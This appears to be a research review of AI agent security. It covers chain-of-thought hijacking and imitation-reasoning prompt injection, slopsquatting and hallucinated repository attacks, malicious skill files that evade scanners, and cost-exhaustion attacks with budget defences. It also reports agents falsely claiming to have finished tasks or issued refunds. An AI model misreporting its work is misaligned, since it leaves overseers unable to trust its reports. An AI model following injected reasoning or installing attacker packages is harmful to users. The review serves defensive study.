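These accounts may describe different failures. The two sudden drops help explain why some weakly trained reasoning models comply with harmful requests that are not hidden in a puzzle. Chain-of-thought hijacking also works on models that normally refuse such requests, and in those attacks the model starts by reasoning about the puzzle. The studies also use different measures, so the same model might show more than one pattern.

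### Reasoning that the attacker writes

In chain-of-thought hijacking, the model writes the long reasoning itself. In H-CoT, one of the earlier attacks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the attacker instead adds imitation reasoning to the prompt so that the safety check appears to have already taken place, according to *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025).

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* why a model might accept such text. They found that models rely more on a passage's style than on the host's label for its source. Text in the style of a model's own reasoning produced internal activity like that of real reasoning, even when it was labeled as user text.

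Researchers tested this type of attack, which uses imitation reasoning, on six OpenAI models that complied with no more than 4% of plain harmful requests or standard jailbreaks. Under the attack, average compliance rose to about 60%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When the researchers reworded the passages to remove their characteristic style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

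This attack doesn't depend on long reasoning, so capping reasoning tokens wouldn't address its cause. It is also more dangerous for agents, because an outsider can put the imitation reasoning on a web page. In Ye and colleagues' tests, agents summarised a page containing an instruction to upload a private file. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one model, where the rate was 26%. With imitation reasoning added, they succeeded 56–70% of the time.

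### Defences that researchers have measured

Zhao and colleagues propose monitoring the refusal signal across layers, penalising its decline during training, and making the model keep attending to harmful parts of the input. They tested none of these ideas. Other teams have tested defences for reasoning models, though mostly against plain harmful requests and older jailbreaks.

One defence is to make the safety decision before the reasoning starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that small DeepSeek models were much safer with reasoning switched off. They trained a small classifier to copy the decisions of a safe model, which could be the same model without reasoning. They then used the classifier to train the reasoning model, so that its internal state reflected the decision before it wrote any reasoning. The classifier isn't needed after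 training, so the defence adds no delay.

With this method, called PreSafe, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with 7.1% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 52.9%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request after each refusal, fell from 44.4% to 3.7%. The trained models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and science questions. Deciding at the start whether to comply could help against chain-of-thought hijacking, because the model decides before it begins reasoning about the puzzle. But this works only if the model recognises the disguised request at that point.

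*First Token Matters* illustrates the difficulty. Its defence, SafeToken, inserts one specially trained token just before the reasoning and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers compared it with two methods that retrain the whole model, again using the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Defence | Complied with plain harmful requests | Complied with jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
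|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| SafeToken | 2.2% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0.3% | 7.8% | 25.2% |
| SafePath | 2.6% | 0.8% | 74.8% |

SafeToken nearly eliminated compliance with plain harmful requests, but almost half of the previously successful jailbreaks still worked. The researchers suggest that a jailbreak makes the request look harmless before the reasoning starts. The puzzle in chain-of-thought hijacking may do the same. SafePath stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but with it the model refused about three quarters of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke mistaken refusals, which would frustrate many users.

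Yin and colleagues tried two ways to repair the drop at the end of the reasoning. In poorly trained models, switching off about 3% of attention heads reduced attack success to below 10%. They also retrained models on the examples with the largest drops. These examples made up less than 2% of the usual safety training data but improved safety about as much as using all of it.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, which monitors a model's reasoning and redirects it early if it becomes unsafe. In tests on models that handle images as well as text, it reduced successful attacks more than the other methods that need no retraining. It added little delay and preserved accuracy on visual mathematics problems.

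Combining simpler measures has been less successful. A length limit, less random output, safety reminders and an extra safety filter together still let through 60% of attempts using the attack in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*. That attack resembles chain-of-thought hijacking more closely than the plain requests in most of the other tests do, so the low success rates in those tests may not hold for hijacking.

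Ri and colleagues applied nine defences to their four models, and none made any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On Qwen3-8B, a method called ThinkSafe cut compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, which did well on the DeepSeek model, raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%. Developers therefore have to test a defence on the model that will use it, with harmless requests as well as attacks.

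## How does an invented package name or address become a way in?

In slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which package names models tend to invent, registers one of them, and waits. The attacker never has to contact the victim or the victim's model, whereas chain-of-thought hijacking works only if the attacker gets past a model's refusal.

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made software that other people publish. Public registries, the main ones being PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, store these packages and deliver them by name. When the shop's agent replaces the old date library, it passes a package name to an installer, which downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. If the model invented the name and nobody has published a package under it, the installation fails harmlessly. But if an attacker has, the installer downloads the attacker's code.

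### Why models invent the same names

A model writes a package name like any other text, without looking it up. Package names follow loose conventions, so familiar parts can combine into a name that looks right but doesn't belong to any package. The security company Aikido describes one such name, react-codeshift, which seems to blend the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Overfull contexts also cause errors, but models invent names even in response to short, simple questions.

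Many real packages go by two names, which adds to the confusion. Python programs that use the imaging package Pillow refer to it as PIL. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that tutorials often use such informal names, and that models from different companies pick up the same wrong name because they train on similar text. Models also overextend naming patterns. The JavaScript framework Ember has built-in parts whose names look like those of separate packages, and models recommend installing them.

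The same invented name recurs because similar requests lead a model to assign similar probabilities to each possible continuation. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had already led models to invent packages and ran each one ten more times. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented names came back every time.

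A name with a 50% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. To appear in all ten 43% of the time, it would need about a 92% chance in each run. Many of these names are therefore close to being the model's standard answer to a particular question, so an attacker who asks that question can predict the name the model will later give other people.

### From invented name to installation

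The attacker asks one or more models many ordinary programming questions and checks which of the suggested packages don't exist. Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in model fees. The attacker then publishes malicious code under one of the missing names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

Later, a developer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The malicious code can run during installation, before the developer's program has used the package. If the developer publishes software that depends on the package, the code can spread to other people's machines.

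A careful developer might look up an unfamiliar package before running it, but many don't. *npx Confusion* describes how Eriksen followed official instructions to run a tool whose package turned out not to exist. If someone had registered the name, the installer would have prompted for confirmation without indicating whether the package was safe. Eriksen writes that he would have just typed "y", as everyone does.

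An agent can remove even that brief pause, because it chooses the package name and runs the installer itself unless the host requires a person's approval. If the name is still unregistered, the installation fails and the error message goes back to the model. The model may then try another name, so the shop's owner may never learn that the first was invented. If an attacker has registered the name, the attacker's code runs with the agent's permissions, which might include access to the customer database.

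### How often models invent packages

In the standard baseline study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of real packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

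In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts once on each of five newer models. Churilov published the results in May and corrected them in November, after checking every name against the live registries.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of responses with an invented package | Share of prompts that got no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
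| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate on the first measure and the lowest on the second, largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, did about as well as the closed ones, so the large gap of 2024 had disappeared among leading models. It is less clear that commercial models had improved, because the 2024 figures didn't have the November correction. That correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, mainly because the earlier method had counted correct references such as PIL as inventions. With the earlier method, the 2026 models had rates between 4.61% and 6.08%, close to the 5.2% of 2024.

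The measured rate also depends on what researchers count as an invented package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for eight models writing Python. The rate would have been 32.3% if the count had included modules that come with Python and need no installation.

How often models invent packages also depends heavily on the task. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found almost no invented packages in 1,134 programs that six models wrote for realistic tasks with mostly well-known libraries. In Churilov's data, the rate was 2–3% for the Stack Overflow questions and about 5% for the model-written prompts. Models seem to invent packages rarely in routine work and more often when a task calls for something obscure.

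*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, August 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. The study gave the model 300 handwritten prompts. A detector checked the packages in each answer and had the model try again if any looked suspicious. The model still failed after its retry on 28.7% of prompts. The failure rate was zero for data-engineering tasks and 73% for one group of prompts designed to make the model invent packages. About a third of all the prompts were adversarial, so the overall rate is weak evidence about normal use.

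Raj and Sahu gave the 85 failed prompts to a larger Llama model, which failed on 71 of them, often by inventing the same names. A second model from the same family is therefore a poor check on the first.

### Names that several models share

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of models from four different companies. More than half of the names differ from a real package by a single character.

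A simple estimate shows how a low rate can still give an attacker many opportunities. Suppose models make a million package suggestions, 5% are inventions, and one name accounts for a thousandth of the inventions. Then

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 50

Whoever registers that name gets 50 chances at an installation. If people or agents act on one suggestion in ten, that makes five installations.

A thousandth of invented mentions is a cautious assumption for a widely shared name. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names made up 2,699 of the roughly 6,360 invented mentions, or about four thousandths each on average. That share would give about 200 chances per million suggestions. But the prompts came from a research collection, and real users may ask about different things. An outsider also can't register every name. Four of the npm names are in a section reserved for the Ember project, and PyPI's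 security team reported that its rules left only 41 names from an earlier version of the list available to register.

There is some evidence that people register invented names, but little evidence that attackers do so often. Of the 2,282 different names that Churilov's models invented, 25 had owners about six months later. One of these packages had contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. Researchers and defenders also register such names so that attackers can't.

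The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed as malware. Registries therefore have a reason to keep those names blocked, but the overlap doesn't show that the earlier attackers got the names from a model. OpenSourceMalware, a podcast about malicious packages, cites an npm package with 168,000 downloads as an example of criminals exploiting an invented name. Download counts include automated copying and scanning, so that figure isn't a count of victims.

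### Invented repository addresses

Agents also fetch software from code-sharing sites such as GitHub, where an address consists of an owner's name and a project's name. People usually remember only the project's name, so a user may ask an agent to download the project without naming its owner, and the model has to fill in the owner's name.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues described an attack on this step that they call HalluSquatting. They asked six models for the command to download each of 15 popular projects, 100 times per project. The models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of answers for the five projects created between 2013 and 2018 and in 92.4% for the ten from 2025, probably because the newer projects were missing from the training data. In 27% of answers about the newer projects, the owner's name was unregistered, so an attacker could have claimed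 it.

When models guess an address, they often repeat the project's name as the owner's name, so an attacker may be able to predict the wrong address without querying a model.

Searching the web first prevented most of these errors. In tests with one coding assistant, 93.4% of addresses were correct when the agent had searched and 0.9% when it hadn't. Whether the agent searched depended on the model and on the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told simply to "clone" one of the projects but searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the clone command, while Gemini 3 Flash did almost the reverse.

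For the full attack, the researchers registered the wrong address that models most often gave for one popular project and put a copy of the project there. The copy contained a script that looked like a routine set-up check but searched the computer for secret keys, which the researchers had replaced with fakes. They then asked six coding assistants to download the project, 20 times each.

| Assistant | Runs that fetched the wrong copy (of 20) | Runs that also executed the script (of 20) |
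|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4 |
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |

Some assistants read the project's instructions and ran the script without further input. Others did so only after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. Success rates ranged from 20% to 65%, but all the results came from one project that models were especially likely to get wrong. Spira and colleagues worked on their own machines and didn't build the botnet, or network of hijacked computers, mentioned in their paper's title.

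They found a similar weakness in how OpenClaw installs its add-on skills. For 14 skills whose names are easy to confuse, 127 of 140 requests led to a name nobody had registered. The assistant often dropped a word from the name, such as "skill".

Most of the companies that replied to Spira and colleagues treated the problem as someone else's responsibility or as outside their reward programmes. GitHub said that letting people register available names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from models and agents. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, said it was considering reserving the riskiest names, which would protect users of any assistant.

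### The package in 237 repositories

An invented name can outlast the session that produced it if the model writes it into a file that other people copy. The invented package name react-codeshift spread this way. It first appeared in a set of 47 model-written skill files that someone uploaded to GitHub in one batch. Other users copied the files, and one copy was translated into Japanese.

When Eriksen found the name of a package that had never existed, 237 repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the name on npm on January 14, 2026 and publishing an empty package under it. Downloads began anyway, and Aikido reports that they continued at a couple a day.

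Nobody was harmed, because the package was empty and Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did. Aikido attributes the continuing downloads to agents that follow the skill files, which is plausible, though a download count can't identify who or what made the requests. Even so, a name that a model invented once had spread to hundreds of projects, and any agent using those files could come across it without inventing the name itself.

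### Skill files that raise or steer invention

The react-codeshift files spread an invented package name by accident. Two studies from May 2026 tested what an attacker could do by writing or altering a skill file.

Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, wrote skill files that encourage a model to be imaginative and thorough but don't name a malicious package. They used an automated search to revise the wording so that models would invent as many packages as possible. On one set of prompts, one file raised the share of responses with an invented package from 3.5% to 57.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024. The same file raised GPT-5's rate from 1.3% to 29.3%. The effect was much smaller for some other combinations of model and prompts.

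The researchers also tested whether agents would go on to install the invented packages.

| Agent program | Ordinary skill file | Altered file | Less conspicuous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.3% | 90.8% | 38.1% |
| OpenCode | 1.1% | 60.3% | 28.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 82.3% | 42.5% |

These percentages are the share of test cases in which the agent ran an installation command for an invented package. The agents appear to have run on the same 2024 Qwen model, so the results may not apply to Claude Code with a current Claude model. In a blind test with ten computer science students, five said they would use the altered file, and all ten said they would use the less conspicuous version.

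The attacker in this study still has to predict which names will come up. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead used skill files to steer models towards one package of the attacker's choice, for example by presenting it as a company requirement. On one set of prompts, the package appeared in 35% of responses from the most resistant of five open models and in every response from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The paper measured whether the models put the package in their code or installation commands, not whether anyone's computer was compromised.

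This is closer to indirect prompt injection than to hallucination, because the model gets the name from the file. When the researchers removed the name or disguised it heavily, the attack stopped working. A reviewer would therefore have a good chance of catching the attack by listing every package a skill file mentions and looking up the unfamiliar ones. That check wouldn't help against Hsu and colleagues' files, which name no malicious package.

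Automated scanners did poorly against both attacks. Of the seven tools that examined Liu and colleagues' files without running them, one identified the files as malicious and another rated them low risk. An eighth tool, which ran the files in an isolated environment, also identified them as malicious. When the researchers revised a file in response to the tools' reports, it passed the static tool that had flagged the original, and the eighth tool lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised file still steered the model in 65.5% of responses, down from 89.7%.

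### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

Looking up each name in the registry before installing it is an obvious defence, but it catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it, when the install would fail anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup finds the attacker's package and the check passes.

Raj and Sahu argue that this gap is already large, because half of the names their detector flagged were on PyPI. That figure probably overstates the danger, since 54 of those 90 flags were for six names such as PIL and skimage, which correct programs use for the real packages Pillow and scikit-image. Installing a package under one of those names could still be a mistake, but the program may be fine. The researchers hadn't checked whether the flagged packages were malicious.

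Methods that stop models from inventing package names often don't protect against invented names that an attacker has already registered. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving models relevant package information to consult cut the average rate of invented names in Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that monitors package names as the model writes them and aims to prevent invention altogether. If either method takes its list of valid names from a public registry, an attacker's package counts as valid as soon as it is registered.

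#### Approved lists and pinned versions

An approved list avoids this problem because the host installs only packages that someone has already accepted. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, a strict list reduced both invented packages and attempts to install them to zero. Checking names against the registry barely changed the rates. A working check should have blocked the invented names because they were unregistered, so this result may depend on how the researchers set up the safeguards.

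But somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent can't use a new library until that person approves it. This is a small burden for the web shop, which may need only a few dozen packages, but it would be a much larger one for a research team that tries new tools every week. The list also has to specify exact names, because approving everything that resembles a known package would let in the near-copies.

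Pinning means recording the exact version of each package, often with a digital fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same files. It protects a project if someone takes over a trusted package and publishes a malicious update, but it doesn't help with the first installation. If the shop's agent adds an invented package that an attacker has registered, the attacker's version is recorded and later installations fetch it too. Pinning is useful against slopsquatting only if the agent can't add entries to the record by itself.

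#### Package age and calibrated detectors

A host can also refuse packages that are only a few days or weeks old. This gives registries and security companies time to find malware and stops attackers who need victims as soon as they register a name, but other attackers can wait until the package is old enough. In Churilov's study, half of the unpublished names that someone later registered were taken within 89 days, so some of those packages were already several months old by November. An age limit also blocks legitimate new software.

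Other warning signs include a missing author, a single release and no link to source code. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten such features, but it only matched a one-line rule that flags any package with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link. An attacker can easily add a link, and the researchers didn't test whether faked details would get past the classifier.

Hillah and colleagues' detector gives the probability that a package is bad instead of a yes or no. A detector is well calibrated if about 30% of the packages it rates at 30% turn out to be bad. The host can then block packages rated above a high threshold and ask a person to review those that are only above a lower one.

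Their detector gives a name that isn't on PyPI a score of 0.98. A package that does exist, but is less than 180 days old and lists no author, gets 0.30. That score starts from a judgement equivalent to having seen three bad packages and seven good ones:

3 / (3 + 7) = 0.30

If a reviewer finds the next such package legitimate, the score falls to 3 / 11, or about 0.27. After 20 legitimate packages in a row, it would be 3 / 30, or 0.10.

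The method is transparent, but the test gives little evidence of how well it catches attackers. Across 1,734 programs, the extra warning signs produced ten flags, all for two real packages. The researchers don't claim that either package is malicious. The test also treated every package on PyPI as genuine, so flagging a registered fake would not have counted as a correct detection. The researchers estimated the 0.30 figure rather than measuring it.

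For now, these signals are better used to decide what a person should review than to let an agent install software on its own. An approved list protects much better where the owner can accept its limits.

### Invented vulnerability reports

Invented claims can also do damage when they reach people instead of installers. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, described the effect on volunteers in a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*. About a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability.

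Each report typically took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team half an hour each, and sometimes much longer. A false report that the sender might have produced in a few minutes could therefore use up one and a half to two hours of the team's time. In January 2026, the project stopped paying cash rewards for vulnerability reports to remove one incentive for sending them.

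## How can failing runs be detected and capped without stopping legitimate work?

A host can count the tokens, calls and money an agent uses without relying on the model's judgement. But it can't tell directly whether the agent has forgotten a rule or is wasting time on a padded tool return, and legitimate work sometimes produces the same counts as a failing run.

### Signals the host can measure

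The host can compare the size of each input with the previous one. The shop's agent normally adds about 2,000 tokens per round. A jump of 15,000 could mean a tool has returned padding, or the agent has opened a long test log it needs. Measuring growth also misses loops made of small steps. In Yu and colleagues' directory example, the agent made 200 calls, mostly to a tool that returned only a short status report.

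Repeated calls are another warning sign. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each action and its result, and raising an alarm if the same hash appeared in the last few rounds. This catches an agent that keeps searching an offline bug tracker. For near-repeats, the guide suggests scoring how similar consecutive actions are in meaning and flagging scores above 0.95, where 1 means identical.

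Exact matching misses a loop when the results keep changing, as when a status tool reports 12 pending updates, then 14, then 11. A host that compares only the calls will catch this loop, but it will also flag an agent that checks every minute whether a build has finished. A near-match rule may flag an agent reading search results page by page. Hou and colleagues faced the same problem when they searched source code for endless loops. Their program filters out paging, streaming and similar harmless loops, and false alarms rose from 6 to 41 when they turned the filter off.

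An attacker can also spread the repetition over several tools, as Lee and colleagues did, so that no single step looks abnormal. To catch this, the host has to look for repeating sequences, such as analyse, validate, refine, analyse, validate, refine.

The host can also check whether anything outside the conversation has changed, such as the number of files that still use the old date library. If that number hasn't changed in ten rounds, the agent may be stuck, or it may be reading the code before its first edit. Research tasks may never change anything. The check can also miss a stuck agent, because one that keeps making and undoing the same edit changes a file in every round without making progress.

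The monitors that Zhou and colleagues tried rarely detected their altered tools. They recommend comparing an agent's tool use with a baseline of normal behaviour. If replacing a library usually costs the shop $1 to $2, a run that reaches $10 is worth checking, even if every step seemed reasonable. Unusually hard tasks will also exceed the baseline, and new kinds of task won't have one. If a padded tool was already in use when the host recorded its baseline, the extra cost will look normal.

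Since every signal has innocent explanations, the host can start with a mild response. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system for analysing DNA data. Its open model sometimes repeats a tool call after the work is done. When the host detects this, it adds a message prompting the model to write its summary. The host did this 14 times in six sessions, and the loop ended in 12 cases. In the other two, the model continued until it reached the hard limit on calls, so the system still needed that limit.

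A stronger response is to summarise progress and restart with a fresh context. The host must then reinsert the owner's rules word for word, because the summary may omit them.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent's own assessment of its progress may be worthless, though asking for it would be easier than using the methods above. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a sign-up page over six rounds to get more simulated visitors to sign up. Across all the runs, the agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups failed to rise in 56% of them.

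The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. The original page produced an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Kept changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the pages and edits | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

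The stronger model had instructions to demand evidence and reject changes by default. It still accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. It could recognise conventional good design, but nothing it read showed how these particular visitors would react. It made no mistakes in a second task, where the page had to meet five written requirements that the model could check by reading the page.

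This small pilot used one agent model and three runs per method, and the researchers wrote the formula that determined how the simulated visitors behaved. Measuring the outcome also has risks, since the simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which a real owner might want to keep.

False reports of success are also common in larger collections of runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks from eight model families. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, the agent claimed to have taken an action, such as issuing a refund, but the records contradicted it. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may explain the difference, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of live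 attack tests, describes several agents that reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not.

Having a second model read the conversation did little to identify false claims of success. Given one run that succeeded and one that falsely claimed success, the best judge in Advani's tests would rank them correctly at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program trained on the wording of past conversations reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. The program avoided this because its training included confident messages from failed runs, but it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. Advani recommends using such programs to choose which runs a person should review.

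### Four limits before the next model call

Li and colleagues concluded from their ThinkTrap attack that counting requests isn't enough to control costs, because a single request can be very expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the size and growth of the model's input, the number of tool rounds and calls, and total spending.

The host applies these limits after a tool return arrives but before adding it to the model's input. At that point, the text can't yet influence the model or incur repeated charges. The host can shorten the return, discard it or end the session without involving the model.

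| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one input | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth since the previous input, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Consecutive rounds with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit also applies to smaller increases if they are large compared with the first input. For example, the moderate setting stops a session whose input grows by more than 2,000 tokens and by more than three times the size of the first input.

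The earlier cost formula can illustrate the spending limit, using a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens, tool returns of 1,000 tokens each and a price of $3 per million input tokens. After six calls, the session has used 27,000 input tokens and cost $0.081. The seventh call raises the total to 35,000 tokens and $0.105, which exceeds a $0.10 cap. The host stops the eighth call, but the session is already half a cent over the cap. If all the moderate limits were active, the limit on consecutive rounds would stop this session slightly earlier. The growth limit would never apply, because each input grows by only 1,000 tokens.

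Half a cent is trivial, but one call with a 500,000-token input would cost $1.50. Khan avoids this by reserving money before each call. The host estimates the most the call could cost, refuses it if the budget is too small, and then releases whatever the call didn't use. In the example, it would refuse the seventh call. But the estimates have to be cautious, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse calls that the budget would easily cover. It also can't guarantee the cap for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the estimate doesn't include.

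Agents that share a budget can spend the same money twice. Suppose $0.10 remains and two agents are each about to make a $0.06 call. If both check the balance before either has paid, both calls go ahead and the agents spend $0.12. Eleven entries in Khan's catalogue involve this kind of fault. In a test, agents sharing an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs. Letting only one agent update the counter at a time prevented overspending in every run. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's much larger program.

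### How the limits performed against attacks

Zhang and colleagues first replayed 41 recorded attacks, using the token counts from each session to work out when a limit would have stopped the attack. All 41 would have ended early under each of the three settings. The growth limit usually acted first, often at the second round. Without it, the other limits still stopped the attacks, but most attacks ran two to four rounds longer.

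The researchers also put the limits into working hosts. In one set of 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23, and the provider's cap on request size stopped the other two before the limits could act. In a separate test with Mistral and an MCP toolkit, the host blocked all ten attack sessions and completed all 20 legitimate tasks. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a defence that blocks only 75% of attacks would still block all ten about 6% of the time.

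A recorded attack can't adapt to the defence, so Zhang and colleagues wrote seven sequences, most designed to stay below particular limits. In one, the input grew by 9,999 tokens per round, one token below the growth limit. The limit on the size of a single input stopped that sequence at the third round, when it had cost $0.103. The moderate limits stopped all seven, and none cost more than $0.105.

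These sequences were also fixed in advance. Nobody has tested the limits against an attacker who watches where sessions end and adjusts the next attempt. Such an attacker might keep every session just below the cap. For the company with 10,000 sessions a day, a $0.10 cap would still allow a bill of about $1,000 a day, roughly seven times the ordinary one. The company therefore also needs a spending limit for the whole account.

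A limit can be almost useless if it is set too high. Lee and colleagues allowed their coding agent 1,000 turns per session, with up to 20 successive tool calls in each turn. Under attack, GLM-4.6 averaged 33.8 million tokens per problem, which would cost about $101 at $3 per million tokens.

### How they performed on legitimate work

The growth limit wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 legitimate runs, which covered 210 scenarios on five combinations of provider and model. Both runs had very short first inputs, so an ordinary tool return was large by comparison. A simpler rule, which stopped any session whose input exceeded 20,000 tokens, had no false alarms in the same runs. But it detected attacks later, at round 4.67 on average, compared with round 2.33 for an adjusted version of the growth limit.

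The limit on consecutive tool rounds did much worse. Zhang and colleagues applied the moderate setting to 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps that had all finished successfully without the limit, and it cut off every one at the sixth round. The 20 legitimate tasks in the live test had only four steps each, so they provide little evidence about longer work.

The shop's library replacement would fail even under the relaxed setting, because it takes at least 20 rounds and the setting allows only 10. At $3 per million input tokens, it would also exceed the $0.50 spending limit on the twelfth call.

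The researchers then let a session continue past the round limit as long as its history wasn't growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows and, combined with the other limits, still stopped the 41 recorded attacks. However, the researchers had used those 60 workflows to design the rule, and the $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of the workflows. A loop of short status checks hardly enlarges the history, so the host would probably have to rely on the spending limit to end it.

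### When a cap stops the wrong work

An attacker can use a cap to stop someone else's work, as with serverless functions. If a padded tool return uses up the session's budget, the host ends the session before the user's task is finished. One aim of Li and colleagues' OTora attack is to push an agent past its time or cost limits.

A shared limit also makes the attacker harder to identify. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., 2026) describes an attacker who brings an agent's usage to just below its limit. The next ordinary user then exceeds the limit with a reasonable request, and the maintainer's records point to that user. Separate allowances for each user would prevent this. A host could also give each outside tool its own allowance, so that one padded tool can't use up the money reserved for the rest of the task.

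A cap can be less disruptive if it rises as a run reaches milestones. Zhang and colleagues tested a budget that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The host checked the milestones itself, without relying on reports from the model or its tools. The shop could set a milestone for when half the files no longer use the old library and their tests pass.

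With checkpoints, the agent completed 22 of 24 workflows, compared with 13 under a fixed 10-cent cap. Nine of the fixed-cap runs ended after the agent had completed nine of the ten milestones, so the host paid for almost all the work and received no finished result. But the checkpoint budget was also larger, and a fixed cap of 16 cents might have done just as well. The researchers say their test can't separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the larger budget. The average session cost 11.3 cents with checkpoints and 9.9 cents without.

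A host can also reserve part of the budget for a final summary. In the earlier example, a $0.10 cap allows six calls. If the host disables tools for the sixth, the model can use that call to list the files it has changed, the tests that still fail and the next step. The owner can then decide whether to pay for more calls. The host should also save the files and test results, because the model's summary may be wrong.

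### Finding missing limits before release

An agent can run out of memory or disk space as well as tokens and money. Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, a testing tool that looks for ways to cause this. It reads the agent's source code to find operations that store data, and works out whether the agent releases that data after a request, at the end of the session or never. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that should trigger those operations. AgentDoS revises the most promising requests until the agent stops responding or the time limit expires.

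The tool found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 now have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One agent limited the number of requests per session and the time for each download but never deleted downloaded files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full. AutoGPT had a similar flaw. It now limits each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and deletes the directory when the task ends.

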